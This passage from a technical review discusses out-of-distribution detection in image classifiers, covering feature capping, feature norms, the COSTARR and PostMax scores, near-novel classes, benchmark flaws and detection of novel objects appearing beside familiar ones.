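A year before Dietterich and Guyer proposed the familiarity hypothesis, Yiyou Sun, Chuan Guo and Yixuan Li reported in *ReAct* that novel images can produce unusually strong features. They compared the last-layer features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet when it was shown ImageNet photographs and when it was shown iNaturalist photographs of classes it had never learned. The average activation was nearly the same for every feature on the ImageNet photographs but varied widely on the iNaturalist ones, where a few features had very high averages. Three other collections of novel images showed the same skew.

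### Capping the strongest features

A very strong feature can raise a logit even if its weight is small. Suppose the toy classifier has an extra feature with a dog weight of 0.5. A novel picture that drives this feature to 20 gains 10 points for "dog", almost as many as the 12 points a real dog gets from fur and snout. Sun and colleagues therefore cap every feature at a fixed value $c$ before computing the logits:

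$$\bar z_j = \min(z_j, c).$$

With a cap of 3, the extra feature adds only 1.5 points, and the real dog still scores 12.

The cap was set so that 90% of activations on known images fell below it. The novelty score was the energy score, $\log \sum_k \exp(\ell_k)$, which behaves like a smoothed max logit. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, capping reduced the share of iNaturalist images accepted from 55.7% to 20.4%. The average share accepted over all four collections fell from 58.4% to 31.4%, while accuracy on known classes dropped only from 75.1% to 73.8%. A much lower cap, at the 65th percentile, raised the average share accepted to 74.6%. Moderately strong activations therefore still help to recognise known images, and only the extreme ones do harm.

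Sun and colleagues traced the extreme values to batch normalisation, a step that rescales values inside the network using their average and variance in the training data:

$$\text{BN}(z) = \gamma\,\frac{z - \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[z]}{\sqrt{\text{Var}_{\text{train}}[z] + \epsilon}} + \beta.$$

Here $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If a value averages 2 on training images with a standard deviation of 0.1, a novel image that produces a 3 is ten standard deviations above the average. To test this explanation, they recomputed the averages and variances on a batch of novel images. The extreme values disappeared, and the AUROC on iNaturalist rose from 0.900 to 0.996, compared with 0.962 for capping. But networks with two other kinds of normalisation also had erratic features on novel images, and capping helped there too, so batch normalisation can't be the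 only cause.

Capping has helped less in newer networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein compared 44 ImageNet classifiers. Capping helped in 32 of them, but it lowered the average share of novel images accepted as familiar only from 53.0% to 51.0%. In a more accurate ResNet-50 than the one Sun and colleagues used, it raised that share from 95.9% to 99.4%.

Capping may also work for reasons that have little to do with novelty. In *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2022) point out that extreme feature values are rare in training, so a classifier has few examples from which to learn how to use them. They limit unusually low values as well as high ones, which also makes scores more stable for known images with odd features. In *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Mondal, Xie and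 colleagues (2026) use assumptions about the novel data to derive the best way to transform features. In their theory, capping suits noisier novel data, and other assumptions lead to other transformations.

A feature can also respond strongly to something familiar. A network can learn a leaf pattern from the backgrounds of its training photographs, and a close-up of a plant might activate that feature far more than any training photograph did because it contains more of the same pattern. Sun and colleagues did not investigate what their strongest features represent.

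### Larger norms in ImageNet networks

Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2024), in *Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement*, found strong responses in newer networks as well. They compared 20 photographs of one ImageNet class, number 990, with novel photographs that a vision transformer had wrongly assigned to that class. The novel photographs came from five collections, 20 from each. The average feature norm was 3.48 for the known photographs and between 5.26 and 5.92 for the novel ones. The novel photographs had high values in features that stayed low for real members of the class.

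Their detector, PostMax, divides the max logit by the feature norm:

$$S_{\text{PostMax}}(x) = \frac{\max_k \ell_k}{\lVert z \rVert}.$$

It then converts the result into a probability, which does not change the ranking of images. For class 990, the ratio averaged 2.64 on known photographs and between 1.49 and 1.84 on novel ones. Multiplying these ratios by the average norms gives logits of about 9 for the known photographs and 8 to 10 for the novel ones, so the max logit alone would have separated them poorly.

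The division removes the response's strength, or norm, and keeps its direction. This can help because, as *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) observes, larger norms tend to come with larger logits and higher class probabilities. A network can therefore appear confident because it responds strongly to the wrong features.

### Why the norm measurements disagree

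Cruz and colleagues knew that their result contradicted earlier reports of smaller norms for novel inputs. They suggest that the number of classes explains the difference, because most of the earlier measurements came from networks with about ten classes. They argue that unrelated features are unlikely to add up to a strong response with so few classes, whereas many small responses can add up in a network with a thousand.

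The available measurements fit this idea fairly well. The plain norm barely separated known from novel images in the ImageNet network that Park and colleagues tested. In a more recent study of a ten-class network, Hassan and colleagues still found the older pattern of stronger features on known images. But small and large networks also differ in design and training, so the number of classes may not be the cause.

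Whether a novel image produces a stronger response can also depend on the measure. Suppose a known image activates ten features at 3 each, while a novel image activates nine at 1 and one at 12. The novel image has the larger norm, 12.4 against 9.5, because squaring gives extra weight to the one extreme value. But its features add up to only 21, against 30 for the known image, and only one of them exceeds 2. Researchers who count active features, as Dietterich and Guyer did, could therefore find a weaker response to an image that has a larger norm.

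Results can also depend on which images researchers compare. Müller and Hein's large norms, for example, came from novel photographs, not random noise. Rabinowitz and colleagues note that norms also differ between known classes, some of which have smaller norms than the novel images and others larger. A comparison within class 990 may therefore not hold for other classes.

Cruz and colleagues recommend testing each network first and, if novel images have smaller norms, multiplying by the norm instead of dividing by it. That test needs examples of novel images, and the result could depend on which examples are used. Researchers could test whether the number of classes matters by training the same network on 10, 100 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with the same number of images each time, and measuring the norms of one fixed set of novel photographs.

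### What small weights hide

Rabinowitz and colleagues, who include three of the four PostMax researchers, consider the larger norms an accidental side effect of something more general. Their attenuation hypothesis starts from two versions of the features. $F$ is the feature vector itself, and $H_k$ is the same vector after multiplying each feature by its weight for class $k$:

$$F = z, \qquad H_k = z \odot w_k.$$

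The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. The entries of $H_k$ add up to the logit and are the contributions that Dietterich and Guyer analysed.

Small weights help classification because a pattern that helps to identify cars should barely affect the score for dogs. Rabinowitz and colleagues checked the weights of Hiera-H, a recent vision transformer. Every feature had a substantial weight for at least one class and a weight near zero for at least one other, and weights near zero were much more common. Most features therefore have little influence on the predicted class's logit, including any that respond unexpectedly to a novel object.

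For example, a hedge clipped into the shape of a dog might have the same features as the leaf-covered dog in the toy network, (3, 3, 0, 0, 4). Its $H_{\text{dog}}$ is (6, 6, 0, 0, 0), the same as an ordinary dog's, so the leaves are visible in $F$ but not in $H$.

A second problem is that real weights are rarely exactly zero. With a weight of 0.1, a feature value of 2 adds only 0.2 to the logit, but a value of 50 adds 5. An unexpected feature can therefore go unnoticed if its value is moderate, while an extreme value can make the image look more familiar.

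### The COSTARR score

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a detector, COSTARR, that uses both $F$ and $H$. It first finds the class $m$ with the highest logit and rescales that logit to lie between 0 and 1:

$$\lambda = \frac{\ell_m - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}.$$

Here $\ell_{\min}$ and $\ell_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest logits on correctly classified training images, and COSTARR cuts off any result outside the range. It then joins the two feature vectors into one longer vector, $C_m = [F, H_m]$, and compares it with $\mu_m$, the average of the same vector over correctly classified training images of class $m$:

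$$\text{sim}_m = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{C_m \cdot \mu_m}{\lVert C_m \rVert\, \lVert \mu_m \rVert}\right).$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so the similarity is 1 when they point in the same direction. The final score is the product of the two parts, and a low value indicates novelty:

$$S_{\text{COSTARR}}(x) = \lambda \cdot \text{sim}_m.$$

If the average dog has features (3, 3, 0, 0, 0), the hedge has a cosine of 0.73 for $F$ alone, 1 for $H$ alone and 0.92 for the joined vector. Its similarity is therefore 0.96, compared with 1 for a typical dog. The leaves lower the score only slightly because the entries of $H$ are larger than those of $F$ in this example. The formula does not put $F$ and $H$ on the same scale, so their relative influence depends on the size of the network's weights. A real dog covered in leaves would get the same score as the hedge.

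Rabinowitz and colleagues interpret the score as an estimate of the probability that an image belongs to a known class and the network has classified it correctly. This requires treating the rescaled logit as a probability, but the formula doesn't guarantee that it is one. The ranking can still be useful even if the probabilities are wrong.

For ImageNet class 389, known and novel images had similar average logits (8.959 and 8.143), but their average COSTARR scores differed much more in relative terms (0.647 and 0.369). These averages cover only one class and do not show how much the two groups overlap.

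The broader results do not depend on one class. The table gives the AUROC on NINCO for five networks trained only on ImageNet.

| Network | Max logit | Max softmax | PostMax | COSTARR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.729 | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.816 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.765 | 0.799 | 0.817 | 0.863 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.820 | 0.831 | 0.864 | 0.875 |
| ViT-H | 0.786 | 0.828 | 0.857 | 0.896 |
| Hiera-H | 0.786 | 0.835 | 0.872 | 0.907 |

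COSTARR did best in every network. It also had the highest accuracy in all 20 combinations of network and novel collection when Rabinowitz and colleagues chose the threshold in advance on separate images. PostMax came second in the four newer networks but last in the ResNet-50.

The advantage did not appear in a first test on text. In *Adapting Feature Attenuation to NLP*, Yang, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2026) trained two small language models, BERT and GPT-2, to sort research abstracts into 132 subjects, and treated 44 other subjects as novel. COSTARR did about as well as the max logit, and max softmax did slightly better than both. All the scores performed poorly on this task, so it was a weak test of their differences.

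### Where the improvement comes from

Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested COSTARR with parts removed. They measured the area under a curve that plots the share of known images classified correctly against the share of novel images accepted as known. A larger area is better. The table shows their results on NINCO.

| Network | Max logit | Similarity of $H$ only | Similarity of $F$ only | Both, without the logit | Full COSTARR |
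|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.625 | 0.365 | 0.681 | 0.690 | 0.699 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 0.735 | 0.772 | 0.773 | 0.775 | 0.782 |
| Hiera-H | 0.706 | 0.807 | 0.809 | 0.809 | 0.812 |

In the ResNet-50, $F$ did far better than $H$. The versions without the logit also chose the class by similarity, so some of this gap may come from misclassified known images. In the two newer networks, $F$ was ahead of $H by at most 0.003 on each of the four novel collections, and combining $F$ and $H$ improved on $F$ alone by no more than 0.003. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that full COSTARR was significantly better than either part alone, but the practical difference was small in the two newer networks.

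The comparison between $H$ and the max logit is harder to reconcile with the attenuation hypothesis. In Hiera-H, the similarity of $H$ alone reached 0.807, against 0.706 for the max logit, although both use features that the weights have already reduced. The main difference is that the logit adds the contributions, while the similarity compares their pattern with the class average. Contributions of (6, 6) and (12, 0) give the same logit but point in different directions. So in the newer networks, adding up the contributions seems to discard much of the useful information. Small weights may still play a part, since $H$ contains weakened traces of the unexpected features.

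### What this means for the hypothesis

Like Müller and Hein's measurements, these findings show that novel inputs do not always produce a weak response. They do little to weaken the narrow reading of the familiarity hypothesis, that a low max logit comes mainly from missing familiar features. A rival account would need strong new features that lower the score. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the strongest features made novel images look more familiar, which is why capping them helped. In class 990, the novel photographs had strong features and logits about as high as those of known ones. Rabinowitz and colleagues accept the hypothesis as a description of logit-based detectors and propose attenuation as the explanation.

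The evidence points to a kind of error that the hypothesis does not describe. The toy detector accepts a cat because the cat has fur and a snout. Cruz and colleagues suggest that a novel image can also get a high logit from many unrelated features that each contribute a little. For example, 1,000 features that each have a value of 1 and a weight of 0.01 add 10 points to the logit, even if the image contains none of the patterns that normally identify the class.

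The broad reading, that every score computed from the features has the same limit, is less well supported. The similarity of $F$ beat the max logit in all three networks, but as with the Mahalanobis score, missing familiar features could explain this just as well as unexpected features could. More direct evidence against the broad reading is that novel photographs assigned to class 990 had high feature values where real members of the class had low ones.

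Even those features were unexpected only for that class. Every feature in Hiera-H has a substantial weight for some known class, so a strong response could come from a familiar pattern in an unfamiliar combination, such as wheels on an object that otherwise resembles a dog. Blurring the novel object would help show whether such features cause the low similarity. If they do, removing them should bring the image closer to the class average.

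## What happens when a novel input shares familiar features?

If detectors work by familiarity, they should accept a new object made of known parts, just as the toy classifier accepted a cat because of its fur and snout. Li and colleagues produced this error in a real network. They trained a ResNet-18 on three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with about 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

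Nothing in this network's training rewarded it for telling dogs from cats. Garrepalli's explanation is that a network needs to keep only about $\log_2 k$ bits about each image to assign it to one of $k$ classes, which is less than two bits for three classes. Fur is enough to separate a cat from an airplane or a truck. A feature for muzzle shape would help distinguish a dog from a cat, but it would hardly lower the training loss.

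A person may not notice which features a novel object shares with a known one. Li and colleagues trained a LeNet-5, a small early image network, on automobiles and trucks. It then labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. Dogs don't look like trucks, but a network with two classes has to learn only one distinction, and the one this network learned happened to put dogs on the truck side. A novel class can therefore look very different from the known classes and still be close to them in feature space.

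### Features that training discards

Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, proved a version of this argument for networks trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope slides. They divide an image $x$ into two independent parts. One part, $x_y$, determines its class, and the other, $x_d$, shows what kind of image it is. They then describe training as minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = I(x; z) - \beta\, I(z; y),$$

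where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalises everything the features $z$ retain about the image. The second rewards what they reveal about the label $y$, and $\beta$ sets the balance. If every training image is a slide, knowing that an image is a slide does not help to predict its label. Retaining that fact adds to the penalty without earning a reward, so the best features satisfy $I(x_d; z) = 0$. They contain no information that could distinguish a slide from a holiday photograph.

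Yang, Kar and colleagues accept that real training may compress features much less than this, and they did not measure the mutual information directly. But their detection results show that the problem can be severe. They trained a network to classify satellite pictures by land use and tested it with max softmax. Its FPR95, for which lower is better, was 41% on land-use classes held out of training and 50% on images from unrelated collections, such as handwritten digits. The detector did worse on the images a person would find easier to reject. For a network trained on slides of colon tissue, FPR95 reached 96% on close-up photographs of textures.

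These are extreme cases. Across ten image collections, max softmax in the same type of network had an average AUROC of 0.783 for held-out classes and 0.874 for unrelated images, so the held-out classes, which are nearer to the known ones, were still harder to detect overall.

### Missing information and unused information

A detector fails either because its features lack the necessary information or because its score doesn't use it. Li and colleagues separated these two errors in four ImageNet networks, two ResNets and two vision transformers. Features are indistinguishable when known and novel images produce the same values, as the cats and dogs nearly did. They are irrelevant when they vary for reasons unrelated to novelty and obscure the features that could help detect it.

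To measure the two errors, Li and colleagues compared three AUROC values. $A_{\text{all}}$ is the value for the Mahalanobis score with all the features, and $A_{\text{best}}$ is the value with only the directions that best separate a particular set of novel images. $A_{\text{oracle}}$ comes from a linear classifier trained on labelled examples of both known and novel images. The shortfall from a perfect score is then

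$$1 - A_{\text{all}} = \underbrace{(1 - A_{\text{oracle}})}_{\text{indistinguishable}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{best}} - A_{\text{all}})}_{\text{irrelevant}} + \underbrace{(A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{best}})}_{\text{other}}.$$

A better score could reduce the second and third terms but not the first. On ImageNet-OOD, whose novel classes were chosen not to overlap in meaning with the known ones, the oracle made errors in all four networks. Even in a much larger transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, its AUROC was more than 0.05 below 1. In the two smaller transformers, irrelevant features explained nearly all the remaining error.

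Irrelevant features can hide a clear signal. Suppose a network has 384 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a novel class raises one of them by 2. A detector that used only that feature would have an AUROC of about 0.92. The Mahalanobis score adds up the squared deviations of all 384. The total averages 384 for known images and 388 for novel ones, but its standard deviation is about 28, so the AUROC is only about 0.54. With ten features instead of 384, the same shift would give about 0.70.

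Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, states the general rule. Suppose known and novel images have the same covariance $\Sigma$, and their average features differ by $\Delta$. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis score then depends on $\Delta$ only through the length

$$\lVert \Sigma^{-1/2} \Delta \rVert.$$

The direction of the shift makes no difference, because a detector fitted only to known images cannot learn which direction matters. In one test, Balachandran used a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and took the novel images from CIFAR-10. A classifier trained on labelled examples from both datasets separated them with an AUROC of 0.953, while the better of two distance scores reached 0.635.

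### How firm is the oracle's limit?

Li and colleagues' oracle can use only a flat boundary, so the error they call irreducible may not be. In Dietterich and Guyer's two-dimensional map, novel images filled the middle of a ring of known clusters, so distance from the centre could separate them but no straight line could. This error also applies only to the last layer, and earlier layers may contain more information about a new object.

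Garrepalli's oracle avoids the first problem because it is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that can draw much more complicated boundaries, but it still made errors. To test whether better features would help, Garrepalli also trained networks on the novel classes and gave the oracle those features. The table shows the AUROC values for networks trained with softmax.

| Test | Max logit | Oracle, ordinary features | Oracle, features also trained on novel classes |
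|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 6 known and 4 novel classes | 0.776 | 0.905 | 0.987 |
| CIFAR-100, 80 known and 20 novel classes | 0.717 | 0.803 | 0.822 |

On CIFAR-10, most of the oracle's errors disappeared when the network had trained on the novel classes, so missing features were probably the main cause. On CIFAR-100, the gain was only 0.019, close to the margin of error. A network with 80 known classes may already have learned most of the features its design allows, and some of these tiny images may be hard to classify with any features.

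### Stripes and other familiar patterns

The Textures collection contains close-up photographs sorted by pattern, and one of its classes is "Striped". Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits separated these pictures from ImageNet photographs no better than chance. A ResNet-50 often classified them with high confidence.

ImageNet includes zebras and tigers, so stripes may activate features that normally count as evidence for those classes. This would make striped fabric the kind of missed novelty that the familiarity hypothesis predicts. Li and colleagues did not examine individual features, so this explanation is untested. A feature-by-feature breakdown like Dietterich and Guyer's could test it by showing whether the features that contribute most also respond to zebras.

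Detectors often accept other novel images as known, too. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet networks on ImageNet-OOD, iNaturalist and Textures, with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. Max softmax accepted an average of 66.5% of the novel images, and the other three logit-based scores, including the max logit, each accepted more than 60%. Müller and Hein found a lower average of 49% for the max logit, but they used different networks and mostly different datasets.

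The results also varied widely between networks. With the max logit, a ResNet-50 accepted 80% of the ImageNet-OOD images and 54% of the textures. The largest transformer accepted 45% and 34%. Better features therefore reduced the error considerably, but the detector still missed almost half of the images from the novel classes closest to the known ones.

### Known images that look novel

The opposite error, flagging a known image as novel, occurs when an image fits several known classes. Logit-based scores barely separated ImageNet photographs with several valid labels from images of novel classes. Li and colleagues found that the networks were much more uncertain about these photographs than about other known images. A threshold strict enough to catch most of the novel images would also flag many of these photographs.

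A simple familiarity account doesn't easily explain this, because a photograph with several known objects should contain many familiar features. The photograph could still get a low score if those features partly cancel out, as they did in the toy example of a dog sitting in a car.

Alternatively, objects in a crowded photograph may be smaller, so each one activates its features less strongly. Li and colleagues measured scores rather than features, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right. Covering one object would help. If covering the car raises the dog logit but leaves the dog's features unchanged, the two sets of features were cancelling out.

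Neither explanation would refute the familiarity hypothesis, which is about novel objects.

### Classes close to the known ones

Researchers had noticed the problem with similar classes before Li and colleagues' paper. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for models' tendency to mistake a novel category, with high confidence, for a known one it closely resembles. In *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques*, Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) compared methods that can train on examples of unwanted classes. Most rejected new pictures of those classes well but did poorly on classes they had never seen, especially under difficult conditions.

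Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, designed a stricter test. They held out a quarter of the classes in a single collection, so that the known and novel images would have as much in common as possible. In the collection of facial expressions, for example, the same face could appear with both a known and a novel expression. Max softmax had an AUROC of 0.708 for expressions, 0.692 for car models and 0.788 for dishes of food.

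Yang, Yu and Desell also tested detectors that learned from the images without labels. On faces and cars, these had AUROCs between 0.46 and 0.55, close to guessing. They explain that a network can learn to tell faces apart without learning anything about their expressions. Labels therefore help a network find useful features, but they don't guarantee features for classes it hasn't seen.

This kind of overlap is hard to rule out in practice. Yang, Yu and Desell point out that a collection of disease images assembled today cannot contain diseases that appear in the future, and that a new disease may look very much like an old one.

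Near-novel classes may also occupy a different part of feature space from the novel images that Dietterich and Guyer mapped. *ICONIC-444* (2026), a dataset of 3.1 million images, includes a task with closely related kinds of wheat sample. On a two-dimensional map, the near-novel samples spread widely and overlapped several known clusters instead of gathering in the middle. Such maps can distort distances, but we would expect this pattern if the samples shared many features with known classes.

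Recent detectors do better on some near classes. In *ClusterMine* (2025), the best AUROC among detectors that combine images and text was 0.860 on SSB, a set of classes similar to ImageNet's, and 0.959 on a newer version of NINCO. However, the large collections of captioned images used to train such networks may include many of these "novel" classes. *BootOOD* (2025) instead trains a small additional network on artificial features placed between the known class averages, and reports consistent gains on similar classes.

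### Problems with the tests

The distinction between near and far classes can be circular. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that the standard ImageNet benchmark sorts its collections by how hard they are to detect, not strictly by similarity of meaning. Detectors therefore do worse on the "near" collections partly by definition. Balachandran retracted a result from an earlier version of the work because of a similar mistake. The gap between labelled and unlabelled detection had seemed to grow as novel classes got closer, but Balachandran had measured closeness with a detection score. With an independent measure, the correlation fell from −0.79 to −0.035. Vaze and colleagues' bird test avoids this problem because it grades novel species by the visible attributes they share with known ones.

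Images labelled as far may not be far either. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) uses CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to compare four such collections, including iNaturalist and Textures, with ImageNet photographs. It scores each picture by its closest match. A threshold that accepted 95% of held-out ImageNet photographs also accepted between 93.7% and 99.3% of the supposedly far images. One picture of an igloo appeared in both ImageNet and one of the novel collections. General visual resemblance is a crude detector, but the result suggests that many "far" pictures contain familiar material.

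Sometimes a supposedly novel class was in the training data. Balachandran found a detector with an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing, on a collection of scanned documents. The documents treated as novel were memos, which the network and the detector had both seen in training. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, the AUROC rose to 0.911. Researchers therefore need to check that a class was absent from the training data before they blame shared features for a missed novelty.

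### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues conclude that these detectors measure the wrong thing. A distance score measures whether an input's features are far from those of the training images, and a logit-based score measures how uncertain the network is about which known label to assign. Neither directly measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

Much of this agrees with the familiarity hypothesis, although Li and colleagues do not cite it. In both accounts, detectors respond to departures from what a network has learned about known classes, because the network was trained without novel ones. But the hypothesis explains why a score is low, while Li and colleagues ask whether the score can be trusted. Their criticism would still apply if novel objects had strong features, because irrelevant directions could obscure those features too.

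Li and colleagues also go further and reject the whole approach of using classifiers trained only on known classes. Their position resembles the broad reading of the familiarity hypothesis, that every score computed from such features has the same limit. But their measurements support a more moderate conclusion. Much of the Mahalanobis score's error came from irrelevant directions, so the features contained information that a better score could in principle use. It is difficult to choose the right directions without knowing what the novel inputs will look like.

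Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that without some assumption about the novel inputs, no detector can guarantee better results than chance. Their argument is that we can divide the known images that receive the same score into two groups, then create a new distribution with more of the first group and correspondingly fewer of the second. If we do this at every score, the distribution of images changes but the distribution of scores does not, so the scores can't be used to tell the two distributions apart.

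*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) extended this argument to show that two different shifts can produce identical scores. In experiments with CIFAR-10, detectors were good at flagging several kinds of unfamiliar input, including butterflies and altered CIFAR-10 pictures. But the scores for these inputs overlapped heavily, so it was hard to tell from a score which kind of input had produced it.

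These proofs use a distribution containing only images that could also have come from the known classes, such as a collection of dogs with more spaniels than usual. They therefore don't show that a detector must miss a particular new animal. The oracle experiments are better evidence for that, because they test features on actual novel classes.

Balachandran's results also suggest that the damage is often limited. In 19 tests with images, text and documents, classifiers trained on labelled examples of known and novel inputs had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00. For most near classes, the best ordinary detector scored only 0.02 to 0.10 below these classifiers, although the gap reached about 0.29 in the hardest test.

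## Is a new thing noticed when it appears beside a familiar one?

A detector can miss a novel object that resembles a known class. It can also miss one with no familiar features if something familiar is next to it, like the potted plant beside the dog in the toy example. Dietterich and Guyer expected real detectors to make the same error because the known object keeps the max logit high. They suggested finding the objects first and then scoring each one separately, but they tested neither the prediction nor this remedy.

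### Pictures with known and novel objects

Yin, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction most directly in *OpenSlot*. They trained classifiers on photographs with a single labelled class from PASCAL VOC and from COCO, another collection of everyday scenes. They measured how well each detector separated known images from two kinds of novel image: those with only novel objects and those that also contained a known one. The table gives the AUROC.

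| Method | VOC, novel only | VOC, novel and known | COCO, novel only | COCO, novel and known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max logit | 0.635 | 0.559 | 0.763 | 0.678 |
| Max logit, vision transformer | 0.921 | 0.672 | 0.906 | 0.738 |
| OpenSlot | 0.932 | 0.713 | 0.916 | 0.749 |

With a known object in the picture, the transformer's max logit lost about three-fifths of its advantage over guessing on VOC and two-fifths on COCO. This supports the prediction, although the AUROC stayed above 0.5. It would have fallen to 0.5 if the novel object had no effect and the known objects looked as usual. But the known objects may have looked different, since objects in crowded pictures are often smaller or partly hidden. Blurring only the novel object in each mixed picture would show how much of the remaining signal came from it.

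Yin and colleagues also trained networks on photographs with several labelled classes. On purely novel pictures, the max logit was already close to guessing or worse, so its further drop on mixed pictures is weak evidence. JointEnergy, which adds up the evidence for every known label, is more informative. In one COCO test, its AUROC fell from 0.920 to 0.577 when known objects appeared beside the novel ones, while that of the Mahalanobis score fell only from 0.823 to 0.740. Mahalanobis was the best whole-image score on mixed pictures in all four tests of this kind. A distance score such as Mahalanobis can react to something extra in a picture, as one did for the dog covered in leaves.

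The familiar thing can also be the background. Ye, Sun and colleagues point out in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) that training photographs of birds and butterflies often show branches or flowers, and so do many novel pictures of nature. A network that has learned to rely on the branches may respond strongly to the novel pictures too. Ye and colleagues looked for positions in each training image where the network gave the correct class a very low probability, treated them as background, and trained the network to respond less strongly there. The feature norms of novel images then fell, and detection improved.

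### Scoring each object separately

OpenSlot is one version of the remedy. It divides each picture into six or seven "slots", feature vectors that compete to represent different regions. Each slot gets its own class scores, and the detector adds up the resulting novelty scores. On the mixed pictures in the table, OpenSlot's AUROC was only 0.041 and 0.011 higher than that of the transformer's max logit. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, OpenSlot accepted 87% of the mixed VOC pictures and 83% of the mixed COCO pictures.

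It is difficult to decide which slots contain objects. In a simpler version, the slot with the highest logit often covered background, so Yin and colleagues trained a second classifier to identify background slots. Adding up the scores also lets familiar objects affect the result. Using only the most novel slot would be closer to what Dietterich and Guyer had in mind, but ordinary background could then trigger a false alarm.

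Ge, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Building One-class Detector for Anything*, kept the scores apart. They looked for ImageNet photographs that contained both a dog and something else. Scores for the whole image, computed with CLIP, barely distinguished these from pictures of dogs alone, with AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.58. Ge and colleagues then used an object detector to draw boxes around the objects, computed a novelty score $S_b$ for each box, and took the largest difference within the picture:

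$$g(x) = \max_b S_b - \min_b S_b.$$

This raised the best AUROC to 0.686 for dogs and 0.885 for birds in the same test. However, the object detector needed a list of things to look for, such as "boat" and "person", so these objects were not novel in the usual sense. Oddly, the whole-image scores failed to separate mixed pictures from pictures with no dog, although familiarity with the dog should have distinguished them.

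A detector could also check whether the things in a picture normally occur together. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a dog and a shark in the sea, where only the dog is a known class. An ordinary classifier relied on the dog, and its confidence was 52.9%. When Dai and colleagues combined predictions from separate slots, confidence fell to 20.8%. Their detector also records which combinations of predicted classes occur in training and scores unseen combinations differently. Its average AUROC on five collections of novel images was 0.860, compared with 0.825 for the max logit. But those collections were not designed to pair known objects with novel ones, so the shark picture is only an illustration. Such a detector might also flag a dog swimming in the sea as novel.

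### Objects that never get a score

Scoring objects separately works only if the system finds them. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) explain in *FindMeIfYouCan* that object detectors are trained to locate known classes and ignore everything else. The detector also discards any box whose confidence is below a threshold, so an unfamiliar object can be ignored or discarded before the novelty score is computed.

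Montoya and colleagues measured how often this might happen in the field's standard benchmark. A detector trained on driving scenes produced no box for 59% of the images in one novel collection. The usual metrics, AUROC and FPR95, cover only the boxes the detector produces, so they ignore these images. If a picture shows a camel and the detector draws its only box around something else that it mistakes for a car, flagging that box counts as a success even though the camel has no box. Montoya and colleagues also found that detectors located novel objects more easily when the objects resembled known classes, but then confused them with those classes more often.

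*Beyond Known Objects* (2026) examined a detector in which the confidence gap between objects and background was 0.530 for known objects but only 0.126 for novel ones. Familiarity therefore affects the search for objects as well as the scoring. A separate measure of whether a region contains any object at all gave a much wider gap.

Differences between image collections can also make per-object methods look better than they are. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) cites an analysis in which VOS, a method that trains on artificial outliers, lost most of its advantage when the known and novel objects both came from COCO.

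Researchers who study obstacles on roads often avoid the search by scoring every pixel. The max logit at each pixel depends mainly on the pixel's surroundings, so a familiar car elsewhere in the scene does little to hide a box in the lane. Some newer methods score regions instead. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) describes one that treats a region as an outlier if it matches no known category, so it still relies on familiarity.

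Local scores like these can work in scenes full of familiar things. On Lost & Found, a test with obstacles on real roads, *OoDDINO* (2025) lists an AUROC of 0.908 for max softmax and 0.968 for Mahalanobis. But obstacles cover few pixels, so false alarms can outnumber correct detections even when the false alarm rate is low. Average precision, roughly the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, averaged over thresholds, was only 40% for max softmax and 57% for Mahalanobis. DenseHybrid, which also trains on examples of outliers, reached 70%.

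### Ink on skin photographs

A mark on a photograph adds something new and may hide very little of it. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, found that the colour of such marks affects how well detectors detect them. The effect is named after a psychology experiment in which people counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts, and many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene. Later experiments found that people more often notice an unexpected object when it resembles what they are watching.

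Anthony and colleagues tested 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks and labelled 11,355 images by the colour of the mark or object that did not belong. Their main example was a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. They trained it on photographs without ink, rulers or colour charts, then tested detectors on photographs with ink or charts. They called a colour "similar" if it was close to the average lesion colour, a reddish brown. Red, orange and yellow counted as similar, while green, blue, purple, black and grey did not.

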